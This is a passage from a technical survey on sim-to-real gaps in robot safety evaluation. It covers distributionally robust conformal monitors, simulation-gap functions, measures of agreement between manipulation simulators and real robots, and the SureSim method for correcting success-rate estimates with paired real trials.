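The smallest z that satisfies this inequality is the worst possible field coverage. The developer looks for the β at which this worst case equals the target. With n simulated runs, the new threshold is the ⌈(n+1)β⌉-th smallest score, as in split conformal prediction but with β in place of the target. Cauchois and colleagues prove that β depends only on f, ε and the target, whatever the distribution of the scores.

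Suppose the target is 90% and the total variation allowance is 0.05. The left side of the inequality simplifies to |β − z|, as in the earlier limit on lost coverage. The developer therefore needs β = 0.95 and must use the 95th percentile of the simulated scores instead of the 90th.

For a Kullback–Leibler allowance of 0.05, the condition at the target is

0.9 ln(0.9/β) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − β)) = 0.05.

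The solution above 0.9 is β ≈ 0.969, so the threshold is about the 96.9th percentile. It is higher than in the first example because a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.05 allows a larger difference between two distributions than a total variation distance of 0.05. By Pinsker's inequality, distributions with that divergence can have a total variation distance of up to about 0.16.

If the real difference is larger than the allowance, coverage falls below the target by a limited amount. In the total variation example, a true distance of 0.10 could reduce coverage from 90% to 85%.

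### When the allowance leaves no useful bound

No finite threshold exists once a total variation allowance reaches the permitted failure rate. With a 95% target, that happens at an allowance of 0.05, and the monitor's lower bound on robustness is then minus infinity.

A Kullback–Leibler allowance always gives a β below 1, but the number of simulated runs needed for a finite threshold grows very quickly. The table shows the percentile and the minimum number of runs for an allowance of 0.05 on each scale.

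| Target coverage | Total variation: percentile | Total variation: runs | Kullback–Leibler: percentile | Kullback–Leibler: runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95 | 19 | 96.9 | 31 |
| 95% | No finite threshold | – | 99.2 | About 120 |
| 99% | No finite threshold | – | 99.9975 | About 40,000 |
| 99.9% | No finite threshold | – | Almost exactly 100 | More than 10²⁵ |

The Kullback–Leibler version is demanding but possible with a fast simulator at a 99% target, and useless in practice at 99.9%. Both kinds of allowance therefore suit moderate targets best, such as the 80% that Zhao and colleagues use.

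A finite allowance in Kullback–Leibler divergence also assumes that the simulator can produce every kind of failure that occurs in the field, because the divergence is infinite if anything that happens in the field has zero probability in simulation. Total variation allows for failures that the simulator can't produce, as long as their total probability is within the allowance.

### The tests with a simulated robot arm

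Zhao and colleagues tested the monitor on a Franka robot arm in Isaac Sim, an NVIDIA physics simulator. The arm picks up a 3-centimetre box, shows it to a human inspector, and puts it down at a target. The rule requires the box to come within 0.2 metres of the target and within 0.9 metres of the inspector, and to move no faster than 0.6 metres per second while it is that close to the inspector.

The "deployed" robot in these tests was also simulated, with the same physics, arm and controller as in the design setting. Each of the box's two horizontal starting coordinates was chosen at random, between 0.40 and 0.60 metres in the design setting and between 0.41 and 0.61 metres in the deployment setting.

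The experiment therefore has an input mismatch but no response mismatch. The two squares of starting positions share about 90% of their area, so the total variation distance between them is about 0.10. Apart from any effect of discarding runs, the distance between the distributions of anything computed from the runs can't exceed that. Zhao and colleagues estimated the distance between the scores at 0.051 for the direct algorithm and 0.076 for the indirect one, and used these estimates as allowances.

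They repeated each test 50 times, with 1,500 calibration runs and 200 test runs. With an allowance of 0.051, the direct algorithm takes the 1,278th smallest score as its threshold, compared with the 1,201st without an allowance. If the estimate is right, leaving out the allowance could lower coverage by at most about five percentage points, so this is a mild test.

The indirect algorithm exceeded 80% coverage in both versions, but this is weak evidence for the allowance, because the algorithm is already cautious. In a simpler example, Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the altitude in one simulated F-16 flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for design and 3.5 feet for deployment. The indirect algorithm reached 80% without an allowance, but the direct algorithm needed its allowance of 0.142 to do so.

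The robot experiment also excluded runs in which the arm failed to grasp the box or finished more than 0.3 metres from the target. A monitor in operation cannot exclude these runs, because it must predict the outcome before it is known. Dropped boxes are among the failures an operator would most want it to predict.

These tests confirm that the method works when the allowance is about right. They give no evidence about the difference between Isaac Sim and a physical Franka arm, which could be much larger than 0.076. For the spacecraft network at a comparable stage, the total variation distance between its scores on renderings and its scores on photographs under harsh light was at least about 0.71. With an allowance of that size, the monitor would have no finite threshold for any target of 29% or more.

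### Where the allowance comes from

Estimating the allowance requires labelled data from deployment. Zhao and colleagues scored 800 runs from each setting, fitted a smooth density curve to each set of scores, and measured the total variation distance between the curves. They did this for three kinds of score and used the largest distance. However, a developer with 800 real runs could calibrate the monitor on them directly.

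Zhao and colleagues also drew the runs for the estimate from the same pool as the test runs. That is reasonable for checking a theorem, and they say they use the estimate only to validate their algorithms. They suggest treating the allowance in practice as a tuning parameter, as in robust control, where engineers design controllers to tolerate a specified range of errors. Engineers can often measure those errors, such as an uncertain payload mass, but it is much harder to tell from experience whether the total variation distance between two sets of prediction errors is 0.05 or 0.15.

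Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the monitor to groups of robots and set the allowance in the same way. Their logic can also express rules about communication between robots. They tested the monitor in Swarmlab, a simulator in which small groups of drones fly between obstacles. The drones had a reference speed of 6 in the design setting and 5.9 in deployment, and the starting positions came from the same distribution in both.

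For a rule about one drone in a group of five, this difference of less than 2% in speed gave an allowance of 0.172. With that allowance, an 80% target puts the threshold at the 97.2nd percentile, and a target of 82.8% or more has no finite threshold. For a rule that also involved communication, the allowances were 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145 for groups of five, seven and ten drones. The difference in speed was the same each time, so the allowance depends on the rule and group size as well as the simulator, and an allowance measured for one system is a poor guide to another.

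It also depends on the network that predicts the drones' movements. Zhao and colleagues compared three networks on the group of five, using a 70% target. The largest estimated distance was 0.217, which would have left no finite bound at an 80% target. In a single trial with 100 test runs for each network, the direct algorithm covered 78%, 69% and 87% of runs. The 69% is within sampling error of the target, but the threshold would cover about 92% of cases if deployment matched the design setting, so the small change in speed used up nearly the whole allowance for that network.

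Without real runs, the allowance ε is a matter of judgement. The proof shows that the bound holds if ε is large enough, so the claim that the simulated data are representative reduces to the claim that ε is large enough. Cauchois and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much shift to expect, but call it "still heuristic". As a reason for caution, they cite the finding that published models' error rates rose by 50–100% on new test sets that other researchers built for two well-known image benchmarks, following the original procedures.

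An explicit allowance makes the assumption easy to challenge. A developer can also find the largest allowance at which the monitor still gives a useful result. Reviewers then only have to judge whether the real difference could exceed that figure, which is easier than estimating the difference exactly.

### Making the allowance smaller

A single f-divergence covers every kind of mismatch. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises Cauchois and colleagues' method for not distinguishing a change in the inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and treats the two separately to obtain smaller prediction sets. In the Franka experiment, the developer could rerun the simulator with the new starting positions. An allowance is more useful for differences that the developer cannot simulate.

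Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce the input mismatch before applying an allowance. Their robot plans a path among other moving agents, whose behaviour depends on an observable condition such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce data for any density. In operation, the robot observes the density, generates a matching calibration set, and adds an allowance for the remaining error in the generative model. This should require a smaller allowance than using one calibration set for all conditions, but the developer still has to find a value for it. They tested the method in another simulator, ORCA.

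Rahaman and colleagues also describe a two-part allowance based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. Every score may change by a small amount, and a small share of scores may change by any amount. If errors may grow by up to 3 centimetres in general and by any amount in 2% of cases, a 90% target requires the 92nd percentile plus 3 centimetres. This suits a simulator whose errors are all slightly too small, where the total variation distance can be large even though the practical difference is minor. An engineer can also check the 3 centimetres with a few measurements.

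### Simulation-gap functions

Another approach measures the gap separately in each situation. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, start from the simple equations engineers use to design a controller. A state x might be a robot's position and orientation, and an input u a pair of speed commands. A simulation-gap function γ(x, u) is an upper limit on the difference between the next state according to the equations and the average next state in a detailed simulator. The simulator is random because it imitates sensor noise and imperfect motors. The designer then looks for a controller that works for every error up to γ(x, u).

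Sangeerth and colleagues construct the function as follows:

1. They choose sample states so that every possible state lies within a small distance of one of them.
2. From each sample state, and for each possible input, they run the simulator for one time step 1,000 times and average the results.
3. They fit a simple function, such as a polynomial, that lies above the measured difference at every sample, plus a margin for the error in the average.
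4. They add a margin for the states between the samples and a second margin for random error.

Step 4 requires the equations, the simulator's average behaviour and the fitted function to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that moving the state by a distance h changes the result by at most L × h, for some constant L. Sangeerth and colleagues consider this assumption mild because the constants can be estimated from data. But an estimate can be too low if the behaviour changes fastest between the samples, and a robot's motion changes abruptly when a wheel slips or the robot touches a wall.

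The confidence level comes from Chebyshev's inequality. If a result has variance V, the average of n runs differs from the true mean by more than δ with probability at most V/(δ²n). A smaller margin δ therefore requires more runs for the same confidence. The inequality holds whatever the shape of the noise, but applying it requires an upper limit on V, which Sangeerth and colleagues estimate from data and then enlarge.

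They tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. An earlier version, in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024), ignored the simulator's randomness, and its controller caused 44 collisions in 1,000 runs from one starting state. The new controller caused none in 1,000 runs from the same state, and they report a guarantee of 95.95%. In a second test, with a pendulum in the PyBullet simulator, the average of 1,000 runs stayed within the safe range, with a reported guarantee of 93.8%.

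The guarantee concerns the average trajectory, which can stay clear of an obstacle that many individual runs hit, so neither percentage is the probability that a run is safe. The 1,000 runs without a collision are better evidence of safety, but only for one starting state in one simulator. The proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and input at a time. A controller relies on the gap function at every state it passes through, so the chance of an error at some point in the run can be much higher than 4.05%.

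Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. With the stated variance limits, the formula gives a guarantee of about 57% for the TurtleBot, not the published 95.95%. The gap function allows a position error of about 0.11 in each time step of 0.01 seconds, but the robot can move only 0.01 in that time at its top speed of 1. No controller could reliably correct errors ten times larger than the robot's own movements. The pendulum figures have the same problem, so the reported guarantees need checking even for the simulators.

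None of these experiments measured a real robot. The function bounds the gap between equations and a simulator, and Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality. Their 2024 version made the same comparison, also with a pendulum and a TurtleBot. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) did so too, using a neural network. Both papers give recent techniques for fitting simulators to real systems as the reason to expect a close match.

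Sangeerth and colleagues name direct measurement with real-world data as future work. In principle, a physical robot could replace the simulator in the procedure, and the result would bound the real gap. But the TurtleBot test repeats each of 441 possible inputs 1,000 times, so even 100 sample states would require 44.1 million trials on the physical robot. A practical version would need far fewer repetitions or stronger assumptions about how the gap varies between states.

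## Robot manipulation simulators: what measures of the gap can show

Researchers can measure the sim-to-real gap directly by running the same robot in a simulator and in the real world and comparing the results. They have often done this in robot manipulation, where an arm picks up, moves or opens things. A program called a policy, usually a neural network, turns camera images into the arm's movements. Most of the comparisons test whether a simulator ranks several policies correctly, but a safety bound needs the failure rate of one policy.

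### SIMPLER

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common laboratory set-ups, one with a Google robot and one with a smaller WidowX arm. Researchers train the policies on real data, then test them in the simulator to save part of the cost of real trials.

Li and colleagues aimed for approximate copies. To match the arm's movements, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated arm followed the recorded path. To match appearance, they placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and recoloured the objects and the arm. For mass and friction, they used typical values for each material.

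Li and colleagues ran more than 1,500 evaluation episodes. On the Google robot, they tested six policies on picking up a drink can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers. Three of the six were versions of one network, RT-1, saved at the beginning of training, after 15% of it and at the end. The simulated success rates had an average correlation of 0.924 with the real ones. Li and colleagues say they want the simulator to preserve the relative performance of policies, and do not expect it to reproduce real behaviour exactly or to replace real tests.

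### Four measures of the gap

The Pearson correlation measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line. If policy i has a simulated success rate x_i and a real one y_i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²).

It is 1 if all the points lie on a rising line, whatever the line's slope and height.

Li and colleagues proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) because the Pearson correlation can be below 1 even when a simulator ranks every policy correctly, and noise can change it a lot when the policies are about equally good. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. Otherwise it is zero. The MMRV is the average of each policy's largest violation. Suppose a simulator swaps two of three policies and ranks the third correctly.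 If the swapped policies have real success rates of 40% and 80%, the MMRV is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0)/3, or about 0.27. If their rates are 40% and 42%, it is about 0.013. SIMPLER's average MMRV on the Google robot was 0.056.

The difference in success rate is a policy's success rate in simulation minus its real success rate. Researchers often average its absolute value over several policies.

Image distances measure how much simulated camera images differ from real ones. Some compare two images pixel by pixel. Others, such as the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compare two collections of images by the averages and spreads of the features a pretrained network extracts from them.

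| Measure | What it compares | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Success rates of several policies | A constant error in every rate, or rates that are all too spread out or too compressed |
| MMRV | The order of several policies | Any error that leaves the order unchanged |
| Difference in success rate | The simulated and real rate of one policy | Errors in individual situations that cancel out |
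| Image or feature distance | The appearance of simulated and real scenes | Whether the policy succeeds |

Of the four measures, only the difference in success rate directly measures the gap that matters for a bound on the failure rate. For a bound from conformal prediction, the gap that matters is between the simulated and real distributions of nonconformity scores, and none of the four measures estimates it.

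### Perfect correlation with wrong rates

Suppose that three policies have the following success rates.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Simulated failure | Real failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| B | 75% | 45% | 25% | 55% |
| C | 95% | 65% | 5% | 35% |

The Pearson correlation is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0, which are both perfect scores, and a developer who uses the simulator to choose a policy will correctly choose C. But the simulator overstates every success rate by 30 percentage points. C fails 5% of the time in simulation and 35% of the time in reality, so a safety case that relied on the simulated rate would understate failures by a factor of seven.

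A developer who knew about the constant error could subtract it, but would need real trials to measure it. For a new policy D, the developer would also have to assume that the same 30-point error applies.

Li and colleagues' own tests contain a milder case. They tested three policies on the drawer tasks, using seven combinations of background, drawer texture and arm texture. Five of the combinations had the same MMRV of 0.087, while the average difference between simulated and real success ranged from 19.8 to 32.8 percentage points. Even the best combination, with an MMRV of 0.050, had an average difference of 13.6 points. In another test, changing masses and friction within plausible limits moved success rates by up to 15%, but the ranking measures stayed good. This helps anyone comparing policies, because friction is hard to measure, but an uncertainty of that size is usually large enough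 to determine whether a failure-rate bound holds.

More realistic textures did not always help. With a real photograph as background, giving the drawer a realistic texture but leaving the arm unmatched increased the average difference from 19.8 to 25.3 points. The difference fell only when the arm matched too. Li and colleagues suggest that inconsistency between parts of a scene may confuse the policies.

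### Simulators from 2026

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automates the construction of the simulated scene. The software takes one video of a real scene, reconstructs each object in three dimensions, and estimates its mass and friction. The paper compares simulated and real results on seven tasks, including some that involve drawers or two arms. Five pretrained policies attempted the four easier tasks without further training. Three policies attempted the three harder tasks after training on 50 real demonstrations of each task.

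The mean Pearson correlation was 0.911 and the mean MMRV was 0.018. Scoring each step of a task, rather than only the whole task, raised the mean correlation from 0.90 (slightly below the 0.911 above) to 0.95. Step scores help with ranking because they give more information about a policy that regularly fails at the last step, but they don't measure the failure rate of the whole task. If a robot completes each of a task's three steps in 90% of runs, the average step score is 90%, but the whole task may succeed in as few as 70% of runs.

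Ranawaka and colleagues also give success rates for three versions of a policy on 13 tasks for which they had generated simulated training data and on 7 others. On both sets of tasks, every version had a higher success rate in simulation than in reality, by 2 to 16 percentage points. The version that did best on the 13 tasks succeeded 61% of the time in simulation and 46% in reality. Two of the versions had been trained in simulation, which may explain part of their gap. The third had not, but its rates were still 2 and 11 points higher in simulation.

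*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) replaces the physics engine with a neural network that predicts the next camera image from earlier images and the robot's commands. For each task, the network learns from about 600 recorded episodes of a real robot. Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of policy, at the end of training and at earlier stages, on pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, placing a mug on a plate and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements of objects in the simulator and in reality.

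Simulated and real scores were strongly correlated in all four tasks. In every task except block pushing, the policies tended to score slightly higher in simulation. Wang and colleagues argue that this bias does not make the simulator less useful, because a policy that does much better in simulation is still likely to do better in reality. That is right for choosing a policy, but when estimating a failure rate, a small bias matters more if the policy rarely fails. If a policy fails in 5% of real runs and 3% of simulated ones, the simulated rate is only two percentage points too low, but that is two fifths of the real rate.

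The real sample also limits conclusions about rare failures. If a policy succeeds in all 20 real trials, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Wang and colleagues use for their error bars, still allows a failure rate of up to 17%. They drew the 20 arrangements from the simulator's training distribution, so the comparison covers situations that the simulator had learned to reproduce.

Their simulator did much better on image measures than four other video-prediction models, with an average FID of 63.5 against 143 to 240 (lower is better). But they compared simulated and real policy scores only for their own simulator, so the results cannot show whether a lower image distance leads to more accurate success rates.

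### How much the correlation depends on the test

SIMPLER's average correlation was much lower in a later test than the original 0.924. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares SIMPLER with two other simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM, on nine tabletop tasks. It uses five vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are policies that follow written instructions. The researchers varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the instruction's wording or the object, and recorded 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The average Pearson correlation was 0.785 for REALM, 0.725 for VLA-Arena and 0.402 for SIMPLER. The robot, tasks and policies all differed from those in the original SIMPLER tests, so it isn't clear which caused the drop.

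These figures are also imprecise. Each correlation compares only five policies, each with about 45 real runs per kind of change, which gives a standard error of about seven percentage points for a success rate near 50%. Even with exact success rates, a Pearson correlation of 0.9 from five policies would have an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.99. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real ranking perfectly under changes in wording and no better than chance under changes in appearance, but some of that difference may be luck.

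The correlation also depends on which policies are compared. A group that includes a barely trained policy has a wide range of success rates, and almost any simulator will rank that policy last. A high correlation is therefore easier to get than it would be among the finished, similarly good policies a developer might consider deploying. Li and colleagues included the earliest version of RT-1, and Wang and colleagues included policies from the middle of training.

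In one experiment from the same comparison, researchers replaced the banana in a REALM task with five other objects, such as a carrot and a hot dog. The success rates changed, but the order of the policies did not. The researchers conclude that small differences in the objects do not explain why one simulator ranks policies better than another. But the failure rate does depend on such differences, so a stable ranking does not show that a simulator's failure rate is accurate.

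Fine-tuning the policies on a small amount of data from REALM before testing them there raised the average rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875, although too much fine-tuning can make a policy memorise fixed movements. A developer who uses this method in a safety case has to check that the policy in the field has had the same fine-tuning, because otherwise the simulated failure rate was measured on a different policy.

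### A policy that succeeded in reality and failed in simulation

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that one policy succeeded in 6 of 50 trials in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real task. A blog post, *Sim-as-eval* (2026), cites this result but misreports the simulated figure as 0 of 50. It concludes that a simulator validated on some policies can be disastrously wrong about another.

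The policy is Open π0, an open-source reproduction of the VLA model π0. Zhou and colleagues tested it alongside five other policies on a real WidowX arm and in SIMPLER. The table gives the number of successes in 50 trials for two tasks with a toy eggplant.

| Policy | Into basket: simulated | Into basket: real | Into sink: simulated | Into sink: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
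| Open π0 | 45 | 7 | 6 | 47 |
| Octo | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SuSIE | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniVLA | 10 | 38 | 2 | 0 |

Correcting Open π0's simulated successes on the sink task from 0 to 6 lowers the MMRV, the ranking measure, from 0.94 to 0. With six successes, Open π0 is the best policy in the simulator, as it is in reality, and the Pearson correlation is 0.85. The simulator therefore ranks the policies well, but it gives Open π0 a success rate of 12% when the real rate is 94%. Averaging over the six policies hides most of this error, because the mean absolute difference is only about 15 points.

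The basket task is stronger evidence against extending a validation to new policies. In simulation, Open π0 had 45 successes and MiniVLA had 10, while in reality Open π0 had 7 and MiniVLA had 38. The Pearson correlation is 0.13 and the MMRV is 0.22. A developer who relied on the simulator would have picked a policy that fails 86% of the time. The simulator also overstates Open π0's success rate by 76 percentage points, which is an error in the dangerous direction.

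SIMPLER already included the basket task, and Zhou and colleagues added the sink task by reversing it. Li and colleagues had validated the WidowX set-up with RT-1-X and two versions of Octo, and reported that it ranked them correctly on all but one task. Zhou and colleagues reused the existing simulated sink, which closely resembles their real one but is not a copy, so a difference between the two laboratories may explain part of the later failure. But they built a matching simulated scene for their drawer, and large errors occurred there too. OpenVLA closed the drawer in 2 of 50 simulated trials and 46 of 50 real ones, while SuSIE closed it in 41 simulated trials and 13 real ones.

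Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap affects each policy differently. Li and colleagues had found that one version of Octo never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one of the adjusted versions of the arm. RT-1-X was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. Tests on the real robot, with its arm wrapped in gift paper, confirmed this difference between the two policies. As with the spacecraft networks that shared one renderer, the gap depends on the policy as well as the simulator. A simulator's accuracy for some policies is therefore only weak evidence about a new one, and a safety case needs real trials of the policy it covers.

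### Agreement across policies and across situations

The simulator was wrong about Open π0's success rate on both eggplant tasks, but adding the tasks together makes the simulator look almost perfectly accurate, with 51 successes in 100 simulated trials and 54 in 100 real ones. The combined figure would be useless if the robot in the field mostly had to fill baskets.

All the correlations discussed so far have one point for each policy, so they can help someone choose between policies. A correlation calculated for a single policy, with one point for each situation, shows whether that policy fails in the same situations in the simulator as in reality.

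Suppose a policy is tested from 100 starting positions and succeeds from 50 of them in reality. It also succeeds from 50 in each of two simulators, though not from exactly the same 50. In the first simulator, the outcome matches reality for 90 positions, and the other 10 are split evenly between false successes and false failures. The correlation across positions is 0.8. In the second, the successes are unrelated to the real ones, so the outcomes match for only 50 positions and the correlation is 0. Both simulators give the correct success rate, so comparing average rates cannot distinguish them.

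Paired real trials correct a simulated failure rate more precisely when real and simulated outcomes are strongly correlated across situations, because the average difference between them is easier to estimate when they usually agree. In the example, the variance of the difference is 0.10 per pair for the first simulator and 0.50 for the second. The variance of the real outcomes alone is 0.25, so with the second simulator, simply adding the average difference to the simulated rate would give a worse estimate than using only the real trials. SureSim, a correction method for robot success rates, relies on this kind of paired comparison.

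Some published tests come close to measuring whether a policy fails on the same trials in simulation and in reality. Li and colleagues changed the background, lighting, table texture, camera position and nearby objects for two versions of RT-1, and compared the effect on each version in the two settings. On average, new patterned tabletops reduced success by 25% in reality and 24% in simulation, and plain ones by 4% and 2%. Such agreement across conditions for one policy can help a developer decide which conditions to test on the real robot. But these figures are averages over many trials, so the policy could still fail on different trials in the two settings. Wang and colleagues used the same 20 starting arrangements in both settings, which would allow a trial-by-trial comparison, but they report only each policy's average.

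*A Practical Recipe* also examines which changes harm each policy most, and rescales the results so that the least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. REALM reproduces the real pattern well, in which changing the object does the most harm and changing the appearance does the least. But the rescaling removes the size of the effects, so a change that lowers success from 90% to 80% in simulation and from 90% to 20% in reality could score 1 in both.

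Zhou and colleagues' AutoEval system allows more real trials by having the robot reset the scene itself and a vision-language model classify each attempt as a success or failure. One arm completed about 850 trials in 24 hours with three human interventions. At that speed, the roughly 3,000 failure-free trials needed to support a failure rate below 0.1% would take less than four days. But the model would have to be far more accurate. It wrongly recorded three of 50 checked trials as successes, and that error rate would hide failures as rare as one in a thousand.

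## Robot success rates: correcting a simulator with a small paired sample

A laboratory that can run only a few dozen real trials of a robot policy can often simulate it thousands of times. The real trials give an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the policy's success rate. Simulation makes the estimate more precise, but it may be badly wrong. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that uses a small number of paired real and simulated trials to correct the estimate from a large simulated sample.

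SureSim applies prediction-powered inference (PPI), a general statistical method from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). In one application, volunteers had classified images of galaxies, and a neural network could classify the same images with much less effort. To show that more than 20% of the galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 449 human labels without the network's predictions and 189 with them. When they instead treated the predictions as true, the interval missed the true share, and the same happened in all their other applications.

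### How the estimate works

The network in the galaxy example sees the same image as the volunteers, but a simulator can't take a real tabletop as its input. SureSim therefore needs a real-to-sim mapping, a fixed procedure that turns a real situation X into a simulated copy g(X). The situation includes the robot, the object, its starting position, the cameras and the lighting. The method then works as follows:

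1. The developer draws n + N situations at random from the operational domain and makes a simulated copy of each.
2. The developer runs the policy in every copy and gives each run a score f between 0 and 1.
3. The developer picks n of the situations at random and also runs the real robot in them, which gives real scores Y. These n cases are the paired sample.
4. The rectifier is the average of Y − f over the paired sample.
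5. The estimate is the average simulated score in the other N situations plus the rectifier:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(g(X_j)) + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f(g(X_i))).

This estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the simulator is. If the policy's true average score is μ in reality and S in simulation, the first term has expected value S and the rectifier has expected value μ − S, so their sum has expected value μ. If a useless simulator gave every run a score of 1, the estimate would equal the average of the real trials. Errors in the mapping cancel in the same way, as long as the developer uses the same mapping for all n + N situations.

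Badithela and colleagues call this the two-stage version. Their main version averages all n + N simulated scores in the first term, including those from the paired sample, which makes slightly better use of the data.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy has a success rate of 0.70 in 60 real trials, 0.80 in the 60 matching simulations, and 0.78 in 1,000 further simulations. The rectifier is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10, so the estimated real success rate is 0.78 − 0.10 = 0.68. This is a little lower than the 0.70 observed in the real trials because the 60 situations were slightly easier than usual, at least in simulation.

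The gain in precision depends on how well the two outcomes agree from case to case. Suppose that real and simulated outcomes both have a standard deviation of 0.45 and a correlation of 0.7. The variance of their difference is 2 × 0.45² × (1 − 0.7) = 0.1215, compared with 0.45² = 0.2025 for the real outcomes alone. By the usual formula for large samples, the half-width of a 95% interval is

1.96 × √(0.1215/60 + 0.2025/1,000) ≈ 0.093.

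The real trials alone give 1.96 × √(0.2025/60) ≈ 0.114. The table shows what happens with other numbers of simulations.

| Additional simulations | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| None (real trials only) | 0.114 |
| 100 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.093 |
| 10,000 | 0.089 |
| Unlimited | 0.088 |

With 100 simulations, the two-stage estimate is less precise than the real trials alone, because the simulated average adds sampling error. More simulations shrink that error toward zero, but they don't reduce the error in the rectifier, which is estimated from 60 pairs. The half-width therefore never falls below 0.088, which a developer could also achieve with 100 real trials and no simulator.

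Even with unlimited simulations, PPI improves on an estimate from the real trials alone only if the difference between real and simulated outcomes, Y − f, has a smaller variance than the real outcome, Y. When real and simulated outcomes have equal standard deviations, the correlation between them must be above 0.5. The simulator's average error does not affect this condition. A simulator that overstates every score by 0.3 is ideal, because a few pairs are enough to measure a constant difference. A high correlation across policies does not show that the condition holds.

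### Intervals for small samples

The factor 1.96 comes from a normal approximation that can fail with 60 trials, especially if nearly all of them succeed. Badithela and colleagues use a method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that is valid for any number of trials, as long as the scores have known upper and lower limits.

The method tests every candidate value m for the mean with an imaginary gambler, who bets half a unit of money that the scores average more than m and another half that they average less. If m is the true mean, both bets are fair, and the probability that either stake ever grows to 1/α units is at most α. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the method rules out every m for which either stake reaches 10 units. The remaining values form the interval.

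Suppose the true success rate is 80% and the candidate rate is 50%. A fair bet on a higher rate could multiply the stake by 1.25 after each success and by 0.75 after each failure. With four successes in every five trials, the stake grows by about 13% per trial, so it rises from 0.5 to 10 units in about 25 trials.

The two-stage version of SureSim computes one such interval for the simulated average and another for the rectifier, then adds the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together. The permitted error is split between the two intervals, with nine tenths going to the rectifier's because the rectifier depends on so few trials. The main version avoids this split by computing a single interval from all the data.

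A developer doesn't know in advance whether the simulator will help, and choosing the narrower of two intervals after seeing both would invalidate the guarantee. Badithela and colleagues therefore also offer a hedged version. It combines a SureSim interval, which gets three quarters of the permitted error, with an interval from the real trials alone, which gets the rest.

### The robot experiments

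Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a Franka robot arm and in a simulated copy of the set-up in ManiSkill3. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. One policy was trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, then tested on the same task with other objects. The other was the pretrained model π0, which they had fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object into a box.

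They scored a real run 0 if the robot did not grasp the object, 0.25 if the object slipped, 0.5 if the grasp succeeded, 0.75 if the robot also carried the object to the right place but failed to release it, and 1 for complete success. The intervals therefore bound an average score, not a failure rate. A robot that always failed at the last step would average 0.75 despite failing every run.

For each estimate, Badithela and colleagues drew 60 paired cases at random from their real data. They repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the results. All the intervals have a confidence level of 90%.

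| | Tomato policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional simulations | 700 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Correlation across pairs | 0.70–0.72 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | Over 25% | Over 20% | None |

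For the tomato policy, SureSim reduced the width of the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. To measure the saving, Badithela and colleagues increased the number of real trials until an interval without simulation was equally narrow. A saving of 25% means that 60 paired cases gave as narrow an interval as 80 real cases without simulation. For this policy, each case was an object that the robot tried from five starting positions, so 60 cases took 300 real runs.

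Simulation narrows the interval less than the variances suggest. Under the normal approximation, the interval for the tomato policy would be about 0.137 wide without simulation and 0.10 with it, a reduction of about a quarter. With the finite-sample method, the reduction is 14%. Guaranteed intervals are wider with or without simulation, and here the guarantee also removed about half of the simulator's advantage.

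More simulations would not have changed these results much. For π0 with four starting positions, SureSim's interval had stopped shrinking by the time 500 simulations had been added. Badithela and colleagues also reused their library of objects to reach 50,000 simulations, but uncertainty in the rectifier still limited how narrow the interval could get.

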